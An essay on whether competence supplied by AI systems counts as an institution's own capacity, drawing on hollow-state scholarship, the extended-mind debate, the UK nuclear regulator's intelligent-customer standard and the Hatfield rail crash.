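# Whether competence held by AI tools counts as an institution's own capacity

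## What institutional capacity means and where the idea of the hollow state comes from

Institutional capacity is an organisation's standing ability to do what it exists to do, such as paying benefits, hearing cases, treating patients or filling orders. Many organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work. Where the software does the skilled part well, the organisation may have become more able, or it may only have gained the use of an ability that someone else holds.

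Two benefits agencies could have equally good results even if only one of them could keep working without AI. Both might use an AI system to read applications, check them against the rules and draft decisions, and both might decide nearly all their cases correctly and within a week. If the system went down, the first agency would slow down sharply but carry on, because its caseworkers know the rules and could decide the urgent claims by hand. The second would stop, because the people who knew the rules have retired and their successors have only ever approved drafts.

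### Capacity, results, authority and money

An institution is an organisation, such as an agency, court, hospital or firm, that has lasting roles, rules and duties and outlives its individual members. Its capacity is what it is able to do over time, while its performance is the results it achieves on a given day. A fire brigade that had no fires to fight last month has no results to show, but it has lost none of its capacity. An office with little capacity can also get good results for a quarter because its cases were easy.

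An institution can have the legal authority to do something but lack the capacity to do it. Jennifer Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, gives an example in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024). In 2017 the Defense Digital Service, a technology team in the Pentagon, ran a contest to find security flaws in its software. Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers, and the team encouraged him to apply for a job. The human resources office rejected him at the first cut because nobody there could connect the programming tools on his résumé with the wording of the job description. Someone advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and try again. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials stepped in. The department had the authority to hire him and a team that wanted him, but its human resources office could not recognise that he had the relevant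 skills.

An agency's budget doesn't show how much capacity it has, because the same total can pay for its own staff or for another organization's.

Pahlka gives a standard definition of state capacity, the form of institutional capacity that applies to governments: "the ability of a government to achieve its policy goals". The definition is useful because it includes whether laws achieve anything once passed, and Pahlka's complaint about the United States is that the intent of Congress's acts is only partly realised. But it doesn't specify who must hold the ability, so a government that met all its goals through hired firms would fully satisfy it. Whether that ability would count as the government's own capacity, meaning capacity properly credited to the government itself, is a separate question that scholars of public administration were debating long before anyone proposed giving casework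 to a language model.

### The hollow state

The American scholars Milward, Provan and Else introduced the term "hollow state" in 1993. According to *The Thinning of Administrative Institutions in the Hollow State*, they adapted it from "hollow corporation", a business term for a company that keeps its name and customers while other firms make its products. In *Governing the Hollow State*, Milward and Provan (2000) used it as a metaphor for a government that relies more and more on outside bodies, many of them nonprofits, to provide social services and act on its behalf. The state keeps the budget and remains responsible for the work.

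They were studying American health and social care. State governments had contracted out these services widely, despite worries about the cost of monitoring the contractors, and *Network evolution and performance under public contracting* identifies mental health as one of the major areas of health care to be contracted out. Arizona relied heavily on this approach. It gave private bodies authority, under contract, to act in its name, and Heinrich (2008), in *A state of agents?*, reports that government rarely appeared in the system except as the source of the money. She adds that Milward and Provan often found as many as four funding links between the source of public funds and their use, several of them outside government. The number of links is a rough measure of hollowness, since each one puts the people who answer to voters a step further from the people who see patients.

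The term first described a way of organising services, but it always had critical overtones. Heinrich draws from Milward and Provan the question of whether handing authority to third parties erodes a government's capability to keep managing the work and its capacity to take the work back. These are different abilities, since a health department might be able to run a tender, read the reports and sack a bad provider, yet have no one who could open a clinic. Milward and Provan also asked how contracting affects the perceived legitimacy of the state, and in 2000 they said that their research had raised this question without answering it.

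Later writers focus on lost ability, using "hollow" to mean that the state has forgotten how to do things itself rather than that it delivers through others. In *Procurement, Capacity and Soverignity*, Moynihan, a scholar of public administration, connects decades of federal contracting with a public sense that government can no longer do basic tasks. He notes that federal policy has long been to contract out wherever a viable commercial provider exists. Future Governance Forum's *The cycle of dependency* traces a similar path in Britain back to Margaret Thatcher's governments, which sold state industries, outsourced public services and hired private consultancies. Liberal Currents' *The Empty Architect*, an opinion essay, goes furthest, claiming that most liberal democracies have outsourced "the state's core cognitive functions".

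The warning is plausible, but it may idealize the past. Heinrich, Hill and Lynn, whose work Heinrich cites, found little evidence that government authority, activity and outcomes had ever been tightly linked. On their account, the newer attention to measured results has revealed weak connections that nobody looked for when oversight meant checking that bureaucracies followed orders. The same caution applies to AI, since an agency that cannot explain its AI-assisted decisions may not have explained its earlier ones well either.

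### The four-city study

The best-known evidence on whether hollowed arrangements work comes from *A Preliminary Theory of Interorganizational Network Effectiveness* (Provan and Milward, 1995), which compared the mental health systems of four US cities. Each system was a network of separate organisations that had to cooperate for a patient to get care. The researchers used surveys, interviews, documents and direct observation, and they judged each network by the outcomes of samples of clients, as reported by the clients, their families and their case managers.

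Four factors explained the differences in effectiveness: the network's integration, the external control over it, the stability of the system, and the resources available to it. Twenty years later, Milward restated the lesson for practitioners in Government Executive's *Can Public Policy Survive Without Government?* (2015). He wrote that governments can get reasonable performance from both for-profit and nonprofit contractors, given reasonable stability, centralisation between the government and the lead contractor, and resources for the number of people served. He thought these conditions take a great deal of forethought, and he worried that carelessly designed privatisation can exceed governments' ability to control it.

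So a hollow state can still have good services. It is less clear what else the study supports. Four cities are too few to separate the effects of four factors, so the word "preliminary" in the title is fair. *Managing the hollow state* (2003) reports that Milward and Provan revisited the theory after following one city's system for four years. Joerg Raab of Tilburg University later replicated the study closely with added data. The USC Bedrosian Center's announcement of his talk, *Heading towards a Network Theory of Effectiveness*, still called the original one of the few studies of its kind.

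A more basic limit is that the study doesn't show whether the state could have taken the work back. Provan and Milward measured how the clients were doing, which is the right way to judge whether patients get decent care. But clients could do well even if the state government could not have run any of those services itself. The study is evidence about performance, in the sense set out above, and about the conditions under which performance holds up.

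Contracting also has preconditions that bear directly on AI. According to Klijn's *Governing Networks in the Hollow State*, the buyer must be able to specify the product and monitor the work. A Detroit case shows how contractors can respond sensibly to a slightly wrong specification and produce worse results. McBeath and Meezan, in research that Heinrich summarises, followed 175 foster children whose care Michigan had contracted to six nonprofit agencies, on terms that rewarded quick permanent placements. Some agencies trained their staff to speed up planning, often by finding relatives early. Children in those agencies' care were less likely to go back to their parents, which is generally the best outcome, and more likely to end up with relatives, where children tend to receive fewer of the services they need.

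For many public problems, no one can write the specification, because most of the work is deciding what outcome to seek. Klijn describes a ten-year Dutch dispute over zinc that leached from building materials into water. Central government, local government and industry each had their own research and could not agree on how dangerous the zinc was. He concludes that contracting suits only cases where the parties already agree on the facts and the type of solution.

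### When the third party is an AI system

All of this also applies when an AI system takes the contractor's place. Someone still has to specify what the system should do and check whether it does it. But an AI system differs from a mental health nonprofit in ways that change the argument.

AI can take part in the judgement as well as the delivery. Contractors already did some of this. Government Executive reported Milward's observation that eligibility decisions and even regulation had spread to many parties inside and outside government, and consultants have long written advice for ministers. But a consultant's report has another firm's name on it, and officials can read it and discard it. An AI system drafts the reasoning in the agency's own case files, and an official signs it. She may not be able to say afterwards which part of the judgement was hers. AI can also be used while people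 are still working out what the problem is, a stage at which Klijn thought contracting unsuitable.

Anyone who holds the model can also copy it. A good nonprofit's skill lies in its people, so a second city that wants the same service has to find another team, while running another copy of an AI system takes only more computers. A small rural office can then draw on the same competence as the capital, a gain that contracting never offered. But one flaw can appear in every office at once, whereas the networks in Provan and Milward's four cities could each do well or badly independently. Copying also lets a supplier hand over the model itself for the institution to run on its own machines, which a contractor could not do with its staff.

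A supplier that runs an AI system on its own computers can also replace the model overnight while the agency's screens look the same as before. When a nonprofit changes, people notice that there is a new director or that the experienced nurses have left. Stability was one of the four factors in the mental health study, and a long contract used to provide a fair amount of it. A long contract for AI may fix the price and the product's name but leave the supplier free to change how the system behaves.

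Work handed to AI may also be harder to take back than work handed to contractors. When a state contracted out its mental health care, the expertise moved to other people, and the state could try to hire them if it changed its mind. If AI comes to do a task everywhere, there may be few people with that expertise left to hire.

### Ways to fail, and three answers

Results in normal times cannot distinguish the northern agency from the southern one, so we have to compare what each could do under strain. Three tests cover most of what people care about. Can the institution still carry out its functions, at least the urgent ones? Can it explain its decisions, so that a person refused a benefit learns the actual reasons and can contest them? Can it notice errors, trace the affected cases and put them right?

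The strain can take the form of withdrawal or compromise. Withdrawal is the loss of access to an AI system, through an outage, a supplier's decision, a change in the law or the institution's own choice. Compromise is a state in which the system keeps working but its output is wrong, manipulated or serving someone else's purposes. Staff notice a withdrawal within the hour but may not notice a compromise for months, while the agency goes on issuing decisions in its own name. Preparing for one does little to prepare for the other. An agency with paper forms and a trained reserve of caseworkers will get through an outage, but it may still approve many corrupted drafts if none of those caseworkers checks the system's work. Excellent auditors will catch the corruption, but if the agency has no reserve, it will have no way to pay anyone after it switches the system off.

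An institution that fails one of these tests may still have capacity of its own. The US Postal Service has used machines to read addresses on envelopes since the 1960s. Pahlka, who counts this as a form of AI, writes that a pause in its use would cripple the service. The Postal Service has therefore done badly on the withdrawal test for decades, yet hardly anyone would say that it does not know how to deliver the mail.

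There are three main views on when competence held by AI counts as an institution's own. On the first, reliable results are enough, so the northern and southern agencies have equal capacity. Some philosophers similarly hold that a notebook its owner always relies on can be part of the owner's mind. On the second, the institution's own staff must keep the expertise, so only the northern agency qualifies. Only its people could judge the work the agency pays for, and so act as what writers on contracting call a smart buyer and regulators call an intelligent customer. On the third, the institution must have secure control of the competence, so the answer depends on a fact the story of the two agencies leaves out, which is whether anyone outside the southern agency could take its AI away or redirect it to other purposes.

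## The case that reliable results are enough

Much of an institution's knowledge is not held by any one person. A tax office keeps its knowledge in files, manuals, forms and a division of labour, and no one who works there has mastered all of it. A new caseworker can apply a statute she has never read because the form lists the right questions in the right order. If a form can hold part of an office's competence, it is hard to see why software could not. Someone who accepts this could easily conclude that an institution's capacity is whatever it can dependably get done, by any means.

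"Dependably" refers to what the institution would get done over a long period, with the usual hard cases, absences and computer faults. By this standard, the southern benefits agency, whose staff only approve the AI's drafts, can match the northern one, whose staff could do the work by hand, as long as the AI is nearly always available and nearly always right.

### Ships, cockpits and committees

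In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes the team that navigates a US Navy ship close to land. Some sailors take bearings on landmarks, another records the figures, and another plots the ship's position on a chart. Hutchins treats the team and its instruments as one system that computes, and he argues that such a system can have abilities nobody could predict from knowing its members. On the trip that gave him the idea, a chief boiler technician told him that in 21 years on Navy ships he had never been on deck when one entered or left port.

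An airliner's cockpit is a smaller example. As a plane slows to land, the crew has to change the shape of its wings at the right speeds or it may stall, and those speeds depend on the plane's weight. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins explains how the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 does this without memorising the speeds. They read the plane's weight from a panel and turn to the matching card in a booklet. For 122,000 pounds, the card gives 227 knots as the slowest safe speed with the wing flaps in and 128 knots for landing with them fully out. The crew props the card where both pilots can see it and slides markers round the rim of each airspeed dial to match. Hutchins calls the booklet a long-term memory of the cockpit. He observed more than 100 flights and never saw a crew fail to work out and set the speeds.

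James Hollan, Edwin Hutchins and David Kirsh draw the boundary of a cognitive process by what its elements do for one another, wherever those elements are. On this account, a model in a distant data centre could be as much a part of an agency's work as the filing cabinet down the hall.

But Hutchins's explanation of why these systems are dependable is less favorable to the southern agency. According to AcaWiki's summary, the main argument of his earlier study *The technology of team navigation* is that knowledge spread across the navigation team keeps the system working when one component fails. The sailors know parts of each other's jobs, whereas the southern agency's staff know very little of the AI's job.

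Institutions also make judgements that their members don't share. Suppose an office pays a claimant only if she is both too ill to work and resident in the country. Of the three officials deciding her case, Anna thinks she is both, Ben thinks she is ill but not resident, and Carol thinks she is resident but not ill. If they vote on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one and the office pays her, although Ben and Carol would both have refused. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases of this kind in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that an organised group can be an agent whose judgements are not simply those of its members. List (2021) treats such groups and AI systems as parallel kinds of non-human agent.

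Not everyone accepts that groups are agents. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's account with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how people come to share intentions, and asks in her subtitle whether groups really exist. Anyone who thinks they don't exist will want to credit all competence to people. But the office in the example still paid the claimant by following a procedure that none of the three officials would have reached alone. If the agency's judgement already comes from a procedure, using an AI system for one step doesn't automatically make the judgement someone else's.

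### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that thinking can happen partly outside the head is *The Extended Mind*, by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998). They begin with Tetris, a video game in which the player fits falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape in the mind takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 300, including 200 to select the button. Research by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers conclude that a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it happened inside the head. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

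Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers say Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

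Clark and Chalmers require that a resource generally be there when the person needs it. Otto can lose his notebook, but they reply that brains fail too, when people sleep, get drunk or undergo surgery. They use the name "Naked Mind" for the opposing picture, in which a person's real abilities are only the ones he carries with him everywhere. The withdrawal test applies the same standard to an agency, so on their reasoning it is too strict. The Postal Service's long reliance on machines that read addresses supports their view.

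If the parity principle were applied to institutions, work that counts as the agency's own when a caseworker does it would also count when software does it at the same point in the process.

### How an agency's AI measures up

Clark and Chalmers think only some of the things a person uses become part of his mind. They point to four features of Otto's use of his notebook: he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he accepts what he reads without further thought, and the information is there because he once consciously accepted it. They aren't sure the last is necessary, since people may pick up beliefs they never consciously endorsed.

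The southern agency meets the condition of constant use because its caseworkers make no decisions without the AI. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail their conditions unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. The agency's caseworkers at least rely on the AI and trust it.

It usually meets the condition of **easy access** too. A short outage is like Otto taking a shower without his notebook, which Clark and Chalmers don't count against him. They do see a problem if the notebook is often missing when he needs it, so average availability is a poor measure. A system that works 99 per cent of the time is down for more than three and a half days a year, which matters far more in the week after a factory closes than in a quiet August.

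The condition of **trust** is odder. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by Clark's critics Adams and Aizawa, reproduces a later version in which he says that the user should not normally subject the information to critical scrutiny, unlike other people's opinions. A caseworker who approves every draft unread satisfies this condition, but nobody would want an agency to work that way, and the cockpit crew doesn't. The crew can rely on the card because, as part of the routine before landing, each pilot compares the markers on his own dial with the card and with the other pilot's markers, and both confirm aloud that they have done so.

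So the condition should be stricter for an institution than for Otto. The institution should be able to act on the AI's output without redoing the work, having checked enough output to know how often and where the AI goes wrong. The results view depends on such checks anyway, because without them nobody knows that the results are reliable. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field experiment with over 750 management consultants in which AI help raised the number of tasks completed by 12.2 per cent and the quality of the work by over 40 per cent. On tasks beyond the AI's abilities, the same help could make the consultants' work worse, so an agency that knew only the average gains would trust the system on tasks it does badly.

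A rented model, which runs on the supplier's computers while the agency pays for access, has the most trouble with **past approval**. Otto wrote his own entries. The agency wrote the rules, guidance and old decisions that the AI consults, so it has approved those, but the AI's skill at reading a doctor's letter came from the supplier's training. That alone doesn't rule the model out, since the agency didn't teach its caseworkers to read either. It tests people with interviews and probation, and it can test a model on past cases before using it. But its approval covers only the version it tested, so if the supplier replaces that version without notice, the agency is using a system that nobody there has approved.

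Generative AI also differs from a notebook in a way that none of the four conditions captures. A notebook returns what Otto put in it, whereas generative AI composes something new. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for this, placing it between what a person intends from within and what extended processes contribute from outside. Clark, as quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, holds that the human organism remains the core and most active element of an extended mind. In the southern agency, however, the software is the most active element in nearly every decision. The same article challenges Clark's requirement that a human be at the centre, and the challenge seems right for institutions, since an agency has offices, rules and duties at its centre rather than an organism.

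### Employees leave too

An agency pays for its caseworkers' skill by the month but doesn't own it. It loses that skill when people resign, fall ill, retire or forget, and sometimes the person who leaves is the only one who understood the old pension rules. Clark and Chalmers allowed that some of a person's beliefs might lie with a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator, given enough trust, reliance and access. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name and whose wife remembered them for him at 36 Final Four tournaments in a row. If competence can count as one's own while it is in somebody else's head, then an agency's competence can be its own even if it is rented.

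AI may preserve an agency's memory better than its staff do. A system that can search every decision the agency has made will find the 2009 case that everyone has forgotten, and its records remain when staff retire. Bullock and colleagues expect AI agents to pick up tacit and institutional knowledge as they work alongside officials, until the people mostly direct the agents and check what they produce. This is a forecast, and tacit knowledge is the kind least likely to be in the files. Still, relying on human memory has not served an agency well if it has lost half its experienced staff in five years.

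The comparison breaks down because an agency usually loses only some of its staff at a time, but would lose an AI system all at once. Suppose an agency has 40 caseworkers, each with a one-in-ten chance of leaving in a given year. It will lose about four of them, and the other 36 will cover for them and train their successors. If the caseworkers decide independently, the agency will practically never lose them all. Now suppose one AI system does the same work, and the agency has a one-in-fifty chance of losing it. The expected loss is smaller, 2 per cent of the agency's capacity against 10 per cent, but if the agency loses the system, it loses all of that capacity.

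How much this matters depends on the work. A library that catalogues its books with AI can wait out a bad month, so the lower expected loss makes the AI worth using, but an agency that pays people's rent can't wait. A defender of the results view can accept this and keep her view if she counts rare bad years when judging what an institution can dependably do. But then she can no longer say that the northern and southern agencies are equal just because their results are equal in ordinary years.

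### The cost of refusing AI

Few real agencies are full of skilled and conscientious officials, so that ideal is a poor standard for judging an agency that uses AI. Pahlka complains that official guidance on AI dwells on what might go wrong if government uses it and rarely mentions the risk of falling further behind the private sector. She worries that even sensible safeguards will cause years of delay. The White House order on AI that she discusses required public consultation, and the usual federal process for making rules after public comment takes four years on average. She also cites the political scientist Joe Soss, whose research in the 1990s showed that taking part in means-tested benefit programmes makes people significantly less likely to vote. Claimants treated the welfare office as evidence of how government works in general. A confusing, insulting benefits office therefore does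 harm beyond late payments, by lowering claimants' opinion of government and making them less likely to vote.

Bullock and colleagues make a broader case about government under artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. They argue that institutions that cannot scale up their work may fail to keep up with the pace of change, and that states may lose legitimacy to private actors with better AI. Good governance, they write, "would essentially demand widespread automation of governance tasks". This follows only if AI is better at those tasks, including the parts that involve listening to people.

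Their example from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on future systems. The IRS has a high audit rate for people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners. Black single mothers face a disproportionate share of these audits. Part of the reason is that a crude program can start and run the audits automatically because the returns are simple, but it can't handle rich people's more complicated returns. A more capable system might ignore low earners' minor discrepancies and also read the complicated returns. If the agency refused better AI, it would keep the worse automation it already has.

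Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, doubts that AI can supply what a badly run agency lacks. She writes that the US Office of Personnel Management could use AI to extract data from scanned retirement files, but pensioners will wait almost as long as before if staff still have to fetch the paper originals from underground storage in Boyers, Pennsylvania, and handle them by hand. She expects institutions that can't define problems or coordinate their work to "simply automate their dysfunction more quickly". Bullock and colleagues report a case that fits her view. A fraud-detection system correctly identified fraudulent firms, which inspections confirmed did not exist, but the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

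None of this contradicts the results view, properly stated, because that view is about what an institution gets done, not how well a model scores on its own task. If pensioners are still waiting, the agency has not gained the capacity to pay them promptly, however good its software is. Lewis makes a point that is harder to reconcile with the view. Because outside firms do most federal IT work, she writes, agencies tend to let them define the problem too, and the firms define it to their own benefit. An agency can then get very reliable results on the wrong problem. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good result, and the results view does not specify who should.

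### Does relying on something make it yours?

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are closely connected. Nerves make a muscle contract, for example, but they are not part of the muscle. In Adams and Aizawa's joke about Clark's theory, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

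They think what matters is the nature of the process. In their view, real thinking involves states that have meaning in their own right, whereas the words in Otto's notebook mean something only because people have agreed on what words mean. They add that brains can handle language and consumer electronics cannot because the two process information very differently. That example is out of date, since the AI that drafts an agency's decisions does handle language, though it may still do so differently from a brain.

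Clark defends the extended mind against the charge of a coupling-constitution fallacy in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, as does Piredda (2017) in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*. The simplest answer is in the original paper, where Clark and Chalmers say that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays. Otto's notebook guides his actions as memory guides Inga's, but a pencil or a rock in his pocket does not.

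A tool can be part of an institution's capacity without having a mind, as a fire engine is part of a fire brigade's. But the objection is harder to dismiss when it is about institutions rather than minds. A hospital needs electricity to operate, yet this doesn't give it the capacity to generate power. Similarly, the southern agency may have a good supply of other people's judgement without having the capacity to make those judgements itself.

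In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher offer a way to tell the cases apart. They deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they think it leaves open when cognition really does spread across a connected system. They argue that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it means and says. A hospital takes no responsibility for how its electricity is generated, whereas a benefits agency issues the AI's decisions as its own, hears the appeals and pays compensation when the decisions are wrong. This difference is real, and I expect most defenders of the results view would welcome it. But it also creates a difficulty for them, because taking responsibility for a judgement means more than signing it, and an agency whose staff can't tell a good draft from a bad one is doing little more than signing.

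### Duties, refusals and overnight changes

Caseworkers have legal duties. They can refuse an unlawful instruction and report the superior who gave it. Bullock and colleagues note that officials have historically brought their own motives and loyalties to the job, and that it is unclear whether AI agents can reliably do the same.

Even if capacity is about whether an institution can act at all, rather than whether it acts rightly, an official's duties can add to it. A brutal police force may be very capable, but a benefits agency exists to pay people what the law gives them, so an official who refuses a minister's order to reject valid claims is helping it do its job. The results view can account for this by asking what the agency would get done under improper pressure as well as on an ordinary day. An AI system might also refuse such an order, but the supplier of a rented model has a large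 say in what the model refuses and doesn't answer to the claimants.

Another reply places the duties on the institution itself. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that some organised groups can bear responsibility that does not reduce to that of their members, which may help when a group causes more harm than individuals can be blamed for. For autonomous AI in high-stakes settings, he proposes that regulators require either that the system be designed to be moral or that someone agree to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, and that a liability agreement works only where there is already good reason to hold the group responsible. An agency can agree to pay for its AI's mistakes, which gives the claimant someone to sue but doesn't add anyone to the office who would have spoken up about them.

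The supplier's power to change the model is a more serious problem, and the extended mind argument makes it worse. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto except that he once wrote down the museum's address in his notebook as 51st Street. He walks to 51st Street, and they say that he believes the museum is there. The two men are internally identical, but their beliefs differ because their notebooks do. If the AI is part of the agency in the way the notebook is part of Otto, then a supplier that updates the model has changed how the agency judges claims, even though nobody who works there has changed their mind. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person, so the stronger the case for calling the AI's competence the agency's own, the more an unannounced update looks like tampering with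 the agency.

Outsiders do often change institutions. Parliament amends the law, and a new minister arrives with new priorities. But caseworkers can read a statute before it takes effect. The MD-80's speed cards are even more stable, since nothing the crew does in flight changes what is printed on them. An agency can get some of that stability from a rented model if the contract fixes the version, requires notice of any change, and leaves time to run old cases through the new version before staff rely on it. Those terms would let it meet the condition of past approval. They won't help for long if the supplier retires the old version and the new one fails the tests.

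## The case that the expertise must sit with the institution's own staff

On the staff view of institutional capacity, competence that an institution buys counts as its own only if its staff can specify what they need, judge what they get and, if necessary, redo the work themselves. For example, an agency that tests a new version of its AI on old cases needs someone who can tell whether the new answers are right.

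If the agency hired another firm to do the judging, it would have to decide whether that firm was any good, and hiring a third firm to check the second would raise the same question again. In some kinds of work, mistakes become obvious, as when a new roof leaks in the rain. Wrong benefits decisions are harder to spot, because a claimant whom the agency wrongly refuses may just go away, and the file on a wrong refusal looks much like the file on a right one. In work like this, the checking has to end with someone who understands it. If that person doesn't answer to the agency, the agency depends on an outsider to judge its own decisions.

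### The smart buyer

Donald Kettl, an American scholar of public administration, made the classic case for in-house expertise in *Sharing Power* (1993). He accepted contracting as a normal part of American government. Goldsmith and Eggers (2004), in *Governing by Network*, quote his remark that public-private partnerships have managed every major federal initiative since the Second World War, including Medicare and the interstate highways. But he worried that competition disciplines suppliers only when the buyer can tell good work from bad. In his account, a smart buyer knows what to buy, whom to buy it from, and what it has received.

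Suppose the southern benefits agency wants a new system. To decide what to buy, somebody has to know which claims are hard and which mistakes hurt claimants most, or the agency will order a system that is fast on the easy claims. To choose a supplier, somebody has to recognize what a demonstration leaves out when the supplier has picked the cases. To find out what the agency has received, somebody has to check real decisions in detail against the law. Agencies can easily neglect this last job because by then they have paid and the drafts are arriving.

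A small railway accident shows what happens when an institution has no expertise to call on. In January 2006 a coal train derailed at low speed on its way from Chalmerston colliery to Ayr. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (2007) found that Scottish Coal had no specialist knowledge of track maintenance, either within the company or available to it, and so could not ensure that its requirements were being met. The freight operator, EWS, had also gone along with an arrangement that set no clear standards. The phrase "available to" suggests that the investigators might have accepted a trusted outside adviser, which slightly weakens the case for requiring in-house expertise.

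Goldsmith and Eggers think public bodies are short of a different skill, negotiating with outsiders. At the Golden Gate National Recreation Area in San Francisco, National Park Service employees made up only 18 per cent of the workforce, and the rest were partners, contractors and volunteers. The park and its nonprofit partner raised more than $34 million to restore a polluted site for which Congress had given no money. The superintendent wanted his staff to see themselves as brokers rather than doers, but Goldsmith and Eggers write that the average Park Service employee has technical knowledge and little experience of such negotiation. The park is good evidence that a small staff can run a large operation, but weaker evidence that brokers can do without technical knowledge, because these brokers worked for a service that had plenty of it.

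### What a nuclear operator has to keep

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has made being a smart buyer a standard that inspectors can check. ONR expects each nuclear site's licensee, the organisation legally responsible for the site's safety, to be an "intelligent customer" for any safety-related work it buys. *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (ONR, 2024) defines this as being able to recognise when work is needed, specify it, set standards for it, supervise it, and decide whether to accept the result.

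A nuclear site licensee must at all times keep enough competent people within its own organisation to control and oversee nuclear safety. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls this the licensee's core safety capability. It includes managers and operators, people who understand the safety case (the documented argument that the plant is safe), and a "design authority" that knows why the plant is built as it is. In its guidance on supervising operations, ONR asks for enough qualified people both to do the licensee's own work and to supervise the contractors on site.

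The licensee can still contract out much of its work, including the writing of the safety case. Its own staff must then be able to check that the contractor used a suitable method and the correct data, challenge the work, understand its limits, and lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator. But ONR accepts that they may not know enough to do the detailed analysis themselves. The most exact version of the staff view in practical use therefore does not require staff to be able to redo the contractor's work.

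ONR prefers direct employees, but contractors can count towards the core if they go through the licensee's own training and work to its arrangements and culture. The firm that designed the reactor can't count, though it may hold detailed knowledge of the safety systems for decades. ONR wants the licensee's design authority to act as an intelligent customer towards such outside designers. By the same reasoning, an AI company's knowledge of its model would never count as the agency's, however long the contract.

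To check all this, inspectors pick some contracted work and ask the licensee how it knew it needed outside help, where the specification came from, how it compared the bids, and why it judged the finished work good enough. They also look at the list of posts that matter for safety, and at what would happen if the only person who could fill one of them left. The board is the final intelligent customer, and ONR wants its members trained for the role. The amount of oversight rises with the risk.

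ONR justifies the standard by citing events that decisions about contractors contributed to, including the 2005 Buncefield oil depot explosion and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. These events are good reasons to worry about how companies use contractors, but they don't show how many accidents the standard has prevented.

### Why it takes knowledge to use knowledge

The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal explained in 1990 why a buyer who knows little about a subject will buy badly. They called a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it "absorptive capacity". This ability depends mostly on related knowledge the firm already has, much as someone who knows algebra learns calculus faster. A firm's own research therefore produces both inventions and the ability to use other people's. A firm that stops doing research because it can buy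 the results elsewhere loses some of its ability to tell which results are worth buying.

Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm which stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up. Its managers won't have the knowledge to see why new developments matter, so they will see no reason to start investing again. An agency in the same position might not notice that anything was wrong.

Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt (2001) studied firms that had avoided the trap. Aircraft engine makers bought much of their engine control systems from specialist suppliers but kept employing engineers who understood those systems, even as the technology moved from hydraulics and mechanics to digital electronics. They needed this knowledge because the technologies in an engine advance at different speeds, and because a change in one part can affect the others in ways nobody predicted.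 The supplier of the control system can't be expected to resolve those problems for the whole engine.

An AI model is likewise one part of a benefits system, and it may change faster than the law, the forms and the appeals procedure around it. If a new version reads doctors' letters more strictly, the supplier may see the change as an improvement in consistency even as the agency's appeals double. Somebody at the agency has to recognise that the new version caused the increase. The comparison is imperfect, since engine makers could lose their business by falling behind on technology. A benefits agency needs the knowledge just as much, but it has no competitors and so is under much less pressure to pay for it.

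### Railtrack and the Hatfield derailment

British Rail, the former state railway, had its own researchers. In the 1970s its technical centre studied rolling contact fatigue, in which the repeated load of passing wheels makes cracks grow in a rail until it breaks. In 1994 the government transferred the track to a new company, Railtrack, which it floated on the stock market two years later. Railtrack's first chief executive cut costs by getting rid of engineers and outsourcing their work wherever possible. For a few years this seemed to work, as Railtrack made annual profits and its share price quadrupled.

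On 17 October 2000 a rail broke near Hatfield under a London to Leeds express travelling at 185 km/h. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. The official report of 2006 found that the rail was full of fatigue cracks. It blamed the maintenance contractor, part of Balfour Beatty, for managing inspection and maintenance badly, and Railtrack for managing the contractor badly.

In *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, the engineer Roger Kemp quotes what the investigators learned about Railtrack's supervisors. One manager could not follow discussions of track work because they were too technical. Another, in charge of quality standards for the zone, told them, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety". His job description required excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety, so on paper Railtrack had kept its expertise.

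Railtrack had also received warnings. In May 1999 its head of track said that poorly skilled work was causing more rails to break, and a letter that December warned that its specification did not guard well enough against this kind of fatigue. Replacement rails were available but never reached the right spot. RSSB's *Remembering Hatfield*, a look back by the rail industry's safety body, concludes that the industry as a whole failed to act on the data it was receiving. Railtrack had the facts, but it seems to have had too few people in the right posts who understood how urgent they were.

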